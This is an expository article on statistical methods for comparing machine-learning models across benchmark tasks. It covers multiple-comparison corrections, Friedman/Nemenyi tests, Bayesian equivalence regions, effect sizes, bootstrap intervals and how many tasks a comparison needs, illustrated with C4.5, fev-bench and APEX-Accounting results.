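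With few tasks, a corrected test may be unable to find any difference, because the sample size limits how small an exact p-value can be. Suppose nine models have six scores each. The smallest one-sided p-value from a rank-sum test is 1/924, or about 0.0011. A heatmap with 72 one-sided cells has a Bonferroni cut-off of about 0.0007, so no cell could pass even if one model's scores were all higher than every other model's. Each model needs at least seven scores for any cell to pass, and with seven, one model must have the higher score in at least 48 of the 49 pairs.

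The table gives the minimum number of tasks for two-sided tests on all pairs at α = 0.05. The signed-rank test needs more tasks because it has fewer possible arrangements.

| Models | Pairs | Bonferroni cut-off | Scores per model, rank-sum | Tasks, signed-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0050 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 7 | 11 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.00026 | 8 | 13 |

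Holm's procedure needs at least as many tasks as Bonferroni's because its first cut-off is the same. Benjamini-Hochberg can find significant differences with fewer tasks if several pairs are completely separated. With nine models and five scores each, it could find significant differences using two-sided rank-sum tests only if at least six of the 36 pairs reached the smallest possible p-value.

### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

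Demšar proposed a different procedure for comparing more than two models. It first tests whether the models differ at all, using a single test called an *omnibus test*, and compares pairs only if that test is significant.

His choice of omnibus test is the Friedman test. It ranks the k models on each data set, with 1 for the best, and averages each model's ranks over the N data sets. If R₁ to R_k are the average ranks, the test statistic is

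χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4].

In the running example, the average ranks are 1.964 for C4.5+m+cf, 2.000 for C4.5+m, 2.893 for C4.5+cf and 3.143 for plain C4.5. If the models performed equally well, each would have an expected average rank of 2.5. The Friedman statistic is 9.28, and the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.026. Demšar prefers a less conservative version of the statistic, which is also significant here.

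The Nemenyi test then compares pairs. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least a *critical difference* apart:

CD = q√(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

The value of q comes from a table and accounts for the number of pairs and the correlation between them. For ten models it is 3.16, compared with 3.26 for a Bonferroni correction of 45 tests, so allowing for the correlation lowers the threshold only slightly. For four models and 14 data sets, the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap between two versions of C4.5 is 1.18, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair, even though the Friedman test indicates that the four versions aren't all alike.

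Demšar also introduced the *critical-difference diagram*, which shows these results on one line. Each model is placed at its average rank, with the best on the right, and a thick bar joins models that do not differ significantly. The diagram takes much less space than a heatmap but leaves out the individual p-values.

When a study only asks whether a new model beats older ones, Demšar advises comparing each older model only with the new one. He shows the benefit with an example that uses plain C4.5 as the control. Its average rank differs significantly from that of C4.5+m+cf under the Bonferroni correction, and from those of both C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+m under Holm's.

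### Using the links between pairs

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, argue that the Nemenyi test is so conservative that it misses obvious differences. They recommend procedures that use the logical links between pairwise comparisons. If models A and B perform equally, and so do B and C, then A and C must also perform equally, so it is impossible for exactly one pair among the three to differ.

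Shaffer's procedure loosens Holm's cut-offs by using the logical links between the null hypotheses. Four models make six pairs. If two of the models differ, each of the other two must differ from at least one of that pair, so at most three of the six null hypotheses can still be true. The second cut-off is therefore α/3, or 0.0167, instead of Holm's α/5, or 0.01. With the exact p-values for C4.5, 0.007 and 0.012, Shaffer's procedure finds that both versions that tune *m* differ from plain C4.5, while Holm's finds only one.

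The Bergmann-Hommel procedure checks every combination of null hypotheses that could be true together. This takes a lot of computing because the number of combinations grows from 51 for five models to 21,146 for nine.

García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 data sets and applied four corrections to the same average ranks. Of the ten pairwise comparisons, 4 were significant under Nemenyi's procedure, 5 under Holm's, 6 under Shaffer's and 8 under Bergmann-Hommel's. Holm's procedure stopped at a p-value of 0.0101, just above its cut-off of 0.0100. They strongly encourage using Shaffer's procedure, since it is hardly more difficult than Holm's, and reserve Bergmann-Hommel's for models that perform similarly.

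The link holds if the null hypothesis is that two models have identical score distributions, but not if it is only that each model wins half of the cross-task pairs. It can also fail for the signed-rank test, because A's differences from C can be asymmetric even if A's differences from B and B's from C are symmetric.

### Results that depend on the other models

The Nemenyi test has low power, but a more serious flaw is that its result for two models depends on which others are in the table, as *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows. Suppose A scores 50 on ten data sets and 80 on ten others, while B scores 80 on the first ten and 50 on the rest. Compared alone, they are equal, and the t-test, sign test and signed-rank test all give a p-value of 1.

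Now suppose we add three models, C, D and E. On the first ten data sets they score between A and B, so B ranks four places ahead of A. On the other ten, none of them scores between A and B, so A ranks one place ahead of B. The average ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference between A and B is significant even though their scores haven't changed.

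A researcher could accidentally cause this by including several weaker variants of a new model in a paper, since they will usually rank just below it. When the new model beats an older rival, the variants often come between them and widen the gap in ranks. When the rival wins, the variants come below both, so the gap is only one place.

Including other models in a comparison can hide a difference between two of them. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, model B was better than model A, and the comparison included three far better models. With 20 data sets, the sign test detected B's advantage 94% of the time and the mean-ranks test 4.6% of the time. The critical difference for the mean-ranks test was so large that B had to beat A on all 20 data sets for the test to detect its advantage.

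Benavoli and colleagues found the same instability with real classifiers on 54 data sets. Under the Nemenyi test, two versions of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, differed significantly in seven of the ten possible groups of four models. The signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time, since it uses only the two models' scores. They recommend replacing the Nemenyi test with signed-rank or sign tests on each pair, followed by a correction for the number of tests.

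Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show that the correction brings back some of the instability, because whether a difference counts as significant can again depend on which other models are compared. From 23 time-series classifiers, they took a core group of four and added every possible set of four others. The six p-values within the core stayed the same, but the added classifiers changed which of them were significant after Holm's correction. The 3,876 sets produced four different patterns of significant results, and the most common pattern appeared in 48% of the sets.

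They blame the addition or removal of models with small p-values. Under Holm's procedure, however, a comparison's cut-off depends on how many p-values are at least as large as its own, so adding a comparison that is significant at an earlier step doesn't make later ones harder to pass. For example, suppose a fifth model joins the running example and comes last on all 14 data sets. This adds four comparisons with p-values of about 0.001, but the cut-offs for comparisons with larger p-values stay the same.

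| Procedure | Four versions of C4.5 | With a hopeless fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni: cut-off for every pair | 0.0083 | 0.0050 |
| Holm: first cut-off for the original six pairs | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg: significant pairs among the original six | 2 | 3 |
| Nemenyi: critical difference | 1.25 | 1.63 |

The hopeless model makes Bonferroni and Nemenyi stricter, leaves Holm unchanged and gives Benjamini-Hochberg an extra significant pair. If the fifth model instead performed much like the others and its four p-values were all large, Holm's first cut-off would fall to 0.005 and Benjamini-Hochberg would find no significant pairs. An author could therefore hide a difference under Holm by adding close rivals, or get more significant cells under Benjamini-Hochberg by adding weak baselines.

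### Should researchers correct at all?

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues conclude that researchers should control the risk of error for each pair separately and leave the p-values uncorrected. They argue that if two models' scores stay the same, the conclusion about them shouldn't change because a study included more models. A correction also raises the risk of missing real differences, which helps authors who want to claim that their model is not significantly worse than the best one.

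Their most difficult objection is that researchers usually try many versions of a new model and publish only one. An honest correction would count every version, which Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues consider infeasible, so they see this as a reason not to correct at all. *evalci* also treats unreported comparisons as relevant, but it includes them in its correction. It can do so because its nine models form 36 known pairs, whereas few researchers keep a full list of abandoned versions.

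Without a correction, more heatmap cells count as significant. The Multi-Comparison Matrix for five time-series classifiers has ten p-values, and the eight below 0.05 appear in bold. Six of these would remain significant under Holm's procedure. One of the two that would not is MultiROCKET's lead over H-InceptionTime, which has a p-value of 0.015.

To avoid overstating such results, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose reading a p-value as a description of how strongly two models' scores differ on the benchmark. They argue that it can't support broader conclusions because researchers pick models and settings that already do well on the benchmark and never draw a new sample of tasks.

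This reading removes the instability, but by the proposal's own terms, a descriptive p-value doesn't indicate how likely a similar difference would be on new data, which is what most readers want to know. It also has no false-positive rate, so the 0.05 threshold for bold type loses its justification. As a description, it is less useful than the mean difference and win count in the same cell because it mixes the size of the difference with the number of tasks.

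Much of the trouble with corrections comes from choosing the family of comparisons after seeing the scores. An author can limit this by naming the family in advance and printing uncorrected p-values beside the corrected ones, so that readers interested in one pair of models, or a different set of pairs, can apply their own correction.

### 351 comparisons on 142 data sets

*Beyond IID* (2026) applies the full procedure, a Friedman test followed by corrected pairwise signed-rank tests, on an unusually large scale. It compares 11 models for tabular data on 142 data sets. All 11 run with default settings, and eight also run after tuning and after tuning plus ensembling, which combines several trained versions. This makes 27 methods and 351 pairs. The Friedman test gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁷³. With so many data sets, 260 of the 351 signed-rank tests (74%) were still significant after correction.

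The study uses Holm's procedure because it doesn't require independent tests, and the tests here all share the same data sets. Strictly, the study uses a variant called Holm-Šidák, which has slightly looser cut-offs and does need some assumption about dependence. The first cut-off is 0.000146 instead of Holm's 0.000142, so the difference hardly matters.

A less obvious weakness is that each method's score depends on the other methods in the comparison. On each data set, the study rescales the errors so that the best of the 27 methods gets 0 and the worst gets 1. A method that fails badly on a data set therefore shrinks the differences between all the others there. The signed-rank test ranks these differences across data sets, so its p-value for two methods can depend on the other 25 even before the correction.

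The study then repeats the whole analysis on 11 subsets of the data, which brings the number of signed-rank tests to 4,212. It corrects for multiple comparisons within each subset but not across subsets.

| Subset | Data sets | Significant pairs out of 351 |
|---|---|---|
| all | 142 | 260 |
| random splits | 103 | 265 |
| high-dimensional | 51 | 207 |
| temporal splits | 21 | 154 |
| grouped splits | 18 | 18 |
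| with text | 16 | 85 |

The 103 data sets with random splits gave more pairs of methods with significant differences than all 142 together, probably because the methods rank differently on different kinds of data. Adding data sets on which the order changes can leave fewer significant differences. TabICLv2, a model pretrained for use on new tables, came first on the data sets with random splits, while RealMLP, a tuned and ensembled neural network, came first on those with temporal or grouped splits.

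In the grouped subset, the test data come from entities, such as hospitals or customers, that are absent from the training data. The study attributes this subset's low count of significant pairs to its small number of data sets. This is partly why, because with 18 data sets and 351 tests, a pair can pass the first cut-off only if the losing method's rank sum is about 7 or less out of 171. But the text subset has 85 significant pairs with only 16 data sets, so the methods' order must also vary more across the grouped data sets than across the text ones.

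The study still treats RealMLP as a robust recommendation for grouped data because of a significant Friedman test. That test shows only that the 27 methods are not all equivalent. Only 18 pairs of methods in the whole subset differed significantly, so RealMLP's best version did not differ significantly from at least eight of the 26 other methods.

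## From a significant cell to a claim that one model is better

If a heatmap cell is still significant after the author has averaged repeated runs, used a paired test and corrected for the number of tests, the author will probably write that model A outperforms model B. This sentence can mean four different things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a p-value across tasks adds |
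|---|---|---|
| A scored higher on these tasks | both models' scores, from enough runs to rule out a lucky one | nothing |
| A will score higher on new tasks of the same kind | tasks that resemble the new ones, chosen without regard to the scores | evidence against chance in the choice of tasks |
| A is ahead by an amount that matters | a margin set in advance and an interval for the difference | nothing about the size |
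| A wins on most tasks | a count of wins | a sign test extends the count to new tasks |

C4.5+cf has a higher average AUC than plain C4.5 on the 14 data sets, 0.809 against 0.805, but it won on only 7 of them. The signed-rank p-value of 0.86 gives no reason to expect a lead on other data sets. C4.5+m did better than plain C4.5 on average and on 10 of the 14 data sets, and its p-value of 0.011 suggests that the lead would carry over to similar data. No test can show whether its gain of 0.0155 matters, because that depends on what someone would use the program for.

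### Why a large p-value does not show equality

The p-value of 0.86 does not prove that tuning *cf* makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for C4.5+cf minus plain C4.5, which is the range of average differences that a paired t-test would not reject at the 0.05 level, runs from −0.015 to +0.022. Tuning *cf* could therefore help more than tuning *m* appeared to, or hurt by about as much.

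Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, notes that some researchers mistake a non-significant result for equivalence. Almost identical p-values can come from very different data. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, compared naive Bayes with AODE, a more elaborate relative of it, on 54 data sets. The p-value was 0.622 on the audiology data set, which concerns hearing, and 0.598 on a breast cancer data set. On audiology, nearly all the differences in accuracy were below one percentage point, which suggests that the classifiers perform alike. On the breast cancer data, they were much more spread out, so the classifiers might or might not perform alike.

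### The region of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues, including Demšar, whose 2006 paper recommended the signed-rank test, want researchers to replace significance tests with Bayesian analysis. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each possible difference is before seeing the data. The analysis then uses the data to update the prior into a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards.

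They then choose a *region of practical equivalence*, or "rope", which contains the differences too small to matter. For classifiers, they suggest one percentage point of accuracy in either direction.

On a data set about squash in storage, called squash-unstored, naive Bayes was 5.6 points less accurate than AODE on average over 100 cross-validation scores. After a correction for overlapping folds, the posterior for the true difference is a t-distribution centred on −5.6 points with a standard error of about 5.7. The areas under this curve give three probabilities:

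- AODE is better by more than one point: 0.788.
- The two are within one point of each other: 0.086.
- Naive Bayes is better by more than one point: 0.126.

The t-test's p-value is about 0.3, so a reader who took "not significant" to mean "equal" would pick the least likely of the three possibilities. Benavoli and colleagues require a probability of at least 0.95 for a decision, and none of the three reaches it, so they would draw no conclusion from this data set.

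They repeated this for every pair of five classifiers on every data set, making 540 comparisons. The t-test found no significant difference in 341 of them. In 74 of those, the probability of practical equivalence was above 0.95, and the other 267 were undecided. Of the 199 significant differences, 142 were also large enough to matter, 51 were undecided, and 6 were practically equivalent.

For a comparison across data sets, they use a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test:

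1. Give each data set a random weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The prior counts as half a data set with a difference of zero.
2. Average the two differences for every pair of data sets, and add up the weights of the pairs whose average is below the rope, inside it or above it.
3. Record which of the three totals is largest.
4. Repeat this 150,000 times. The probability of each outcome is the share of repetitions in which its total was largest.

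The table compares the results with ordinary signed-rank p-values. J48 is a version of C4.5, J48gr is a variant of J48, and HNB is another relative of naive Bayes.

| Comparison | Signed-rank p | First better | Practically equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and J48gr | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| naive Bayes and AODE | 0.000001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| HNB and J48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
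| naive Bayes and J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| AODE and HNB | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |

J48 and J48gr would have a dark cell in a heatmap, although they are practically equivalent. The cell for AODE and HNB and the cell for naive Bayes and J48 would both be pale, but AODE and HNB are probably equivalent, while naive Bayes and J48 almost certainly are not. J48 is probably better than naive Bayes, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

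The 0.956 for AODE and HNB is the probability that "within one point" is the most common outcome in step 2. It doesn't mean that their average accuracies are within a point of each other, or that they perform alike on every data set.

The method also depends on choices that the data don't determine. A rope of half a point would make fewer pairs equivalent, and Benavoli and colleagues say that other fields may need a different width. They admit that the 0.95 cut-off brings back some of the black-and-white thinking they object to. The prior, which counts as half a data set, matters little in this case. When they moved it to either extreme, the probability for AODE and HNB ranged from 0.950 to 0.961.

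A rope in percentage points cannot cover tasks with different metrics. Wainer instead defines the rope by the probability that one algorithm beats the other on a data set, and treats the two as equivalent if that probability is close to one half. Under this definition, a model that always wins by a tiny margin would count as clearly better, so Wainer also proposes counting wins as ties when they are very small relative to the noise on that data set.

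### Equivalence without a prior

Researchers can also use ordinary tests to show that two models, A and B, are equivalent. They choose a margin and use one-sided tests on two hypotheses, that A is worse than B by more than the margin and that A is better than B by more than the margin. If they can reject both, they conclude that the difference lies within the margin. Wainer notes that these *equivalence tests* are uncommon in machine learning.

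*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates that a developer needs 2,164 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU to show that a compressed model is within two percentage points of the original, but only 749 from GPQA, a harder set of science questions. The difference comes from churn, the share of questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly, rather than from difficulty. Churn is 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA.

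Both counts fit a formula that gives each one-sided test 80% power on its own. If the two versions are equally accurate, both tests succeed only about 60% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the developer would need about 3,000 MMLU questions or 1,040 GPQA questions.

### Measuring the size of a lead

An *effect size* describes how large a difference is. Unlike a p-value, it does not shrink or grow systematically as the number of tasks increases. The measures below all compare C4.5+m with plain C4.5.

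| Measure | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| mean difference | 0.0155 | average gain in AUC |
| median difference | 0.008 | gain on a typical data set |
| win rate | 0.79 | share of data sets won, ties counting one half |
| probability of superiority | 0.55 | chance that a random score of C4.5+m exceeds a random score of plain C4.5 |
| Cohen's d for pairs | 0.76 | mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences |

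The mean is twice the median because of the large gains on lymphography and rheum. The probability of superiority makes the lead look negligible because it compares scores from different data sets, as the rank-sum test does. For models tested on the same tasks, the win rate better measures how often one beats the other.

Demšar doubted that equal gains on different data sets are equivalent. In Wainer's example, raising accuracy from 76% to 78% removes a twelfth of the errors, but raising it from 96% to 98% removes half.

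Reporting only p-values can make many small differences look impressive. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on ten data sets of questions about tables. They took about 100 questions from each data set and presented every table in 35 ways, for example as a web page or with its rows shuffled, which gave about 3,500 scores per model and data set. They ran signed-rank tests on each pair of models for each data set and combined the p-values across data sets. All 91 pairs differed significantly, but nearly all had a Cohen's d below 0.5, which the researchers consider relatively small.

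They suggest that the large sample explains the contrast. The effective sample is also smaller than it looks, because the tests treated the 35 versions of a question as independent when they are repeated measurements.

The method of combining p-values adds to the problem, because the combined p-value can be small even if two models differ on only one data set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both have an average score of 0.50, but Claude leads by 0.08 at labelling table columns and GPT-4o leads by 0.06 at summarising tables. Opposite leads like these can make the combined p-value tiny even though neither model is better overall.

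A difference can still be important when d is small. Suppose model A correctly answers 20% of questions that model B gets wrong, and B correctly answers 10% that A gets wrong. A's accuracy is ten points higher, which most users would notice, but d is only 0.19 because the difference between the models varies so much from question to question. Authors should therefore report the difference in the units of the metric, with an interval.

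### Bootstrap intervals over tasks

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, report intervals instead of p-values. Their benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks, such as predicting energy demand or shop sales. They compare two models by win rate and by a *skill score*, which measures how much model A reduces forecasting error relative to model B. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean, across tasks, of A's error divided by B's. Halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out, giving a skill score of 0.

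They compute 95% intervals by resampling as in the cluster bootstrap, but draw individual tasks instead of groups of tasks. Each of the 1,000 resamples contains 100 tasks and keeps all the models' errors on a task together.

If the interval for the win rate excludes 0.5, one model wins significantly more often. If the interval for the skill score excludes 0, one model has significantly lower errors on average.

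Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model from Amazon, was significantly ahead of all the others. The next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, had heavily overlapping intervals, and Shchur and colleagues conclude that either could have come second with a different mix of tasks. Their order also depends on the metric. TiRex has the higher skill score for predicted ranges (42.6% against 42.2%), while TimesFM-2.5 is ahead for single predicted values (30.2% against 30.0%).

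A bootstrap over the 14 data sets gives an interval of about 0.006 to 0.026 for the mean difference between C4.5+m and plain C4.5, and 0.57 to 0.96 for C4.5+m's win rate. Both intervals exclude the values for equal models (0 and 0.5), but they are wide. C4.5+m could win on barely more than half of similar data sets or on nearly all of them. The t-test's interval for the mean difference is slightly wider, 0.004 to 0.027, and is the safer choice with so few data sets.

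### 36 pairs of models on 160 accounting tasks

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) combine a corrected significance matrix with differences and intervals. They gave nine language models 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts, set in ten fictional companies. A model's score on a task is the share of grading criteria it meets, averaged over three runs. They ran a paired t-test on the task scores for each of the 36 pairs of models and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

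After correction, 34 of the 36 differences were significant. Their matrix shows the difference in percentage points for each pair, with stars for significance, so a reader can see its size and direction. The two exceptions were both between neighbours in the ranking:

- Muse Spark 1.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 5.1.
- GLM-5.2 led Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.4.

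These results don't show that the models in either pair are equal. Muse Spark's true lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be as large as 5.1 points, more than the statistically significant 3.8-point lead that the top model, Claude Fable 5, had over Muse Spark.

The count of 34 significant pairs makes the ranking look a little more certain than it is. All 28 pairs that were two or more places apart differed significantly, but only 6 of the 8 neighbouring pairs did, and 3 of those 6 only narrowly. The tasks also come in groups of 16 per company and share files, but the leaderboard's bootstrap intervals resample tasks individually. The results are therefore better evidence about new tasks in these ten companies than about other companies.

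Benchek and colleagues also count how many tasks each model wins, where a win means solving a task perfectly in at least one run when the other model never did. Muse Spark won 18 tasks and Claude Fable won 16, with 126 ties. They conclude that Muse Spark wins more tasks and Claude Fable wins by larger margins. But the difference between 18 and 16 could easily be chance, and most of the ties are tasks that neither model solved perfectly, on which one may still have met more criteria.

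### How many tasks a comparison needs

A researcher can estimate in advance how many tasks it takes to detect a given difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the standard formula for paired scores,

N* = (2.80 × σ/δ)²,

where δ is the difference between the models and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

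Suppose two models answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, and their results have a correlation of 0.30. The variance of the differences is then about 0.327, and the formula gives 1,028 questions. Kotawala warns that three common power calculators can lead users to half this number. The calculators are built for independent samples, and the common shortcut of multiplying their output by 1 minus the correlation leaves out the second model's variance.

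Kotawala calls a gap *resolved* if the benchmark has at least N* questions. Among five small open models on four benchmarks, 11 of the 40 pairwise gaps were unresolved, including all seven gaps of two points or less. All gaps above five points were resolved. For the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models were unresolved. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for related questions within a subject. Resolving one gap of 6.6 points required 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after this adjustment, because the lead came mainly from a few subjects.

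"Resolved" is a stricter label than "significant". When δ is the observed gap, a gap is resolved only if its p-value is about 0.005 or less. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, two models were 0.46 points apart with a p-value of 0.049, but the benchmark had only half the questions needed to resolve that gap. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, this ratio of available to needed questions contains no more information than the p-value, but benchmark designers can use it to work out how many questions to add.

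The formula also gives the number of tasks a comparison needs. With the observed gap and spread, comparing C4.5+m with plain C4.5 takes about 14 data sets, which is the number available, and comparing C4.5+cf with plain C4.5 would take about 540. Based on the intervals in APEX-Accounting, confirming Muse Spark's lead of 1.2 points would take roughly 3,600 tasks, and confirming GLM-5.2's lead of 1.9 points would take about 1,100.

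Adding tasks doesn't reduce every kind of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studies benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. If the judge favors some models, the bias stays the same size however many questions are added, and only adding other judges can reduce it.

APEX-Accounting uses a single judge, which Benchek and colleagues compared with human experts on 40 runs from each of three models. The precision and recall they report imply that the judge accepted about 5% more criteria than the experts did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and slightly fewer for Claude Fable and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the 5% excess held across the benchmark, it would add about 2.5 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, twice the gap between its score and Muse Spark's. The sample is small and didn't include Muse Spark, but none of the intervals accounts for this source of error.

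### Choices that no test can repair

All of these methods assume that the researcher chose the tasks, metrics and baselines without knowing which model they would favour. Suppose models A and B are equally good and each wins 15 of 30 tasks. An author who reports only ten of A's wins gets a signed-rank p-value of 0.002, and readers cannot detect the selection from the table.

Researchers have plenty of room to choose data sets that favour their model. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 studies of methods for choosing a model's input variables. The studies used between 2 and 19 data sets, although many more were available, and readers couldn't tell whether anyone had selected favourable ones. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that selectively choosing four data sets, a common number in that field, could make 46% of the models look like the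 best and put 77% in the top three.

Choosing the metric afterwards has a similar effect. In APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable has the highest average score, Muse Spark solves the most tasks at least once in eight runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol solves the most tasks in all eight. Benchek and colleagues name the average score as their main metric and publish the others, so readers can see that the winner depends on the metric. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, hold the forecasting methods fixed, change one of the evaluator's decisions at a time and record how the winner changes. They argue that benchmark design often decides which method wins.

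Unequal tuning can make an ordinary model look better than its rivals. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect, on 2,047 data sets, of trying ten configurations and keeping the one with the best *test* score. This raised AUC by an average of 0.040 over a configuration picked at random, with gains on 92% of the data sets. Larger data sets did not reduce the effect. Part of the gain may be real, since some configurations are better than others, but the full gain is more than twice C4.5+m's lead over plain C4.5. It is also so consistent that a paired t-test on 14 data sets would typically give a p-value of about 0.004. A new model tuned this way would therefore look significantly better than an equally good baseline with default settings.

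Even when tuning is done properly, a significant result can be misread. C4.5+m is the same algorithm as plain C4.5, except that its *m* was tuned on the training data. Demšar's study was about tuning, so this was a fair comparison. If someone renamed C4.5+m and presented it as a new algorithm, the p-value would be just as small, but the claim would be wrong.

A test is also misleading if a model was trained on the test data. Shchur and colleagues require developers to report which fev-bench data sets a pretrained model was trained on, and they replace its results on those tasks with those of an older model. This affected 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0. The rule relies on developers' honesty because no one can reliably detect such training from outside.

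The tasks may also not represent any wider population. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept those from the ten companies on which three older models scored lowest. Choosing hard tasks leaves room for the scores to differ, but the 160 tasks are no longer typical of accounting work, and the selection may be unfair to those three models and their relatives. Benchek and colleagues reply that successors of two of the three came first and third.

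In fev-bench, 46 of the 100 tasks include extra information such as prices or promotions, which Chronos-2 can use and most of the other pretrained models don't. On the 42 tasks where this information changes over time, Chronos-2's skill score against a simple baseline is 47.0% with the information and 40.9% without it. Some of the developers of Chronos-2 also worked on fev-bench. Including such tasks is reasonable because shops know their prices in advance. But every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same 100 tasks, so bootstrapping doesn't measure how the ranking would change if far fewer tasks had extra information.

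### Does a fixed benchmark need a test at all?

Some comparisons are only about the tasks at hand. Wainer gives the example of an election, in which every vote counts towards the result and no one tests whether the winner's lead is significant. Kotawala similarly argues that unless a benchmark's questions are a sample from a larger set, the gap between two models on them is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test.

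A p-value across tasks adds nothing when the tested tasks are the only ones of interest, as in a competition with a published set of tasks or a company that will use a model for exactly the jobs it tested. A language model's answers can still change from run to run, so a single run per task isn't enough to measure the gap between two models exactly, but repeated runs solve that problem.

Most readers of a machine-learning paper care about tasks it didn't test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy can be known precisely while generalized accuracy remains uncertain.

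In APEX-Accounting, one model's lead on the main set of tasks did not hold on a second set. Muse Spark scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the 160 tasks, but on ten public tasks set in an eleventh company, a law firm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3% and Muse Spark 52.4%. Ten tasks are too few to show which model is better at law-firm accounts, but an accountant at a law firm could not safely rely on the leaderboard either.

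The fixed-benchmark view is therefore a good reason to leave out the p-values and limit the claim to the benchmark. It can't justify a heatmap of p-values across tasks, because those p-values describe what might happen on a different sample of tasks. An author who includes such a heatmap makes a claim about other tasks, and needs to say which tasks those are and why the benchmark resembles them.
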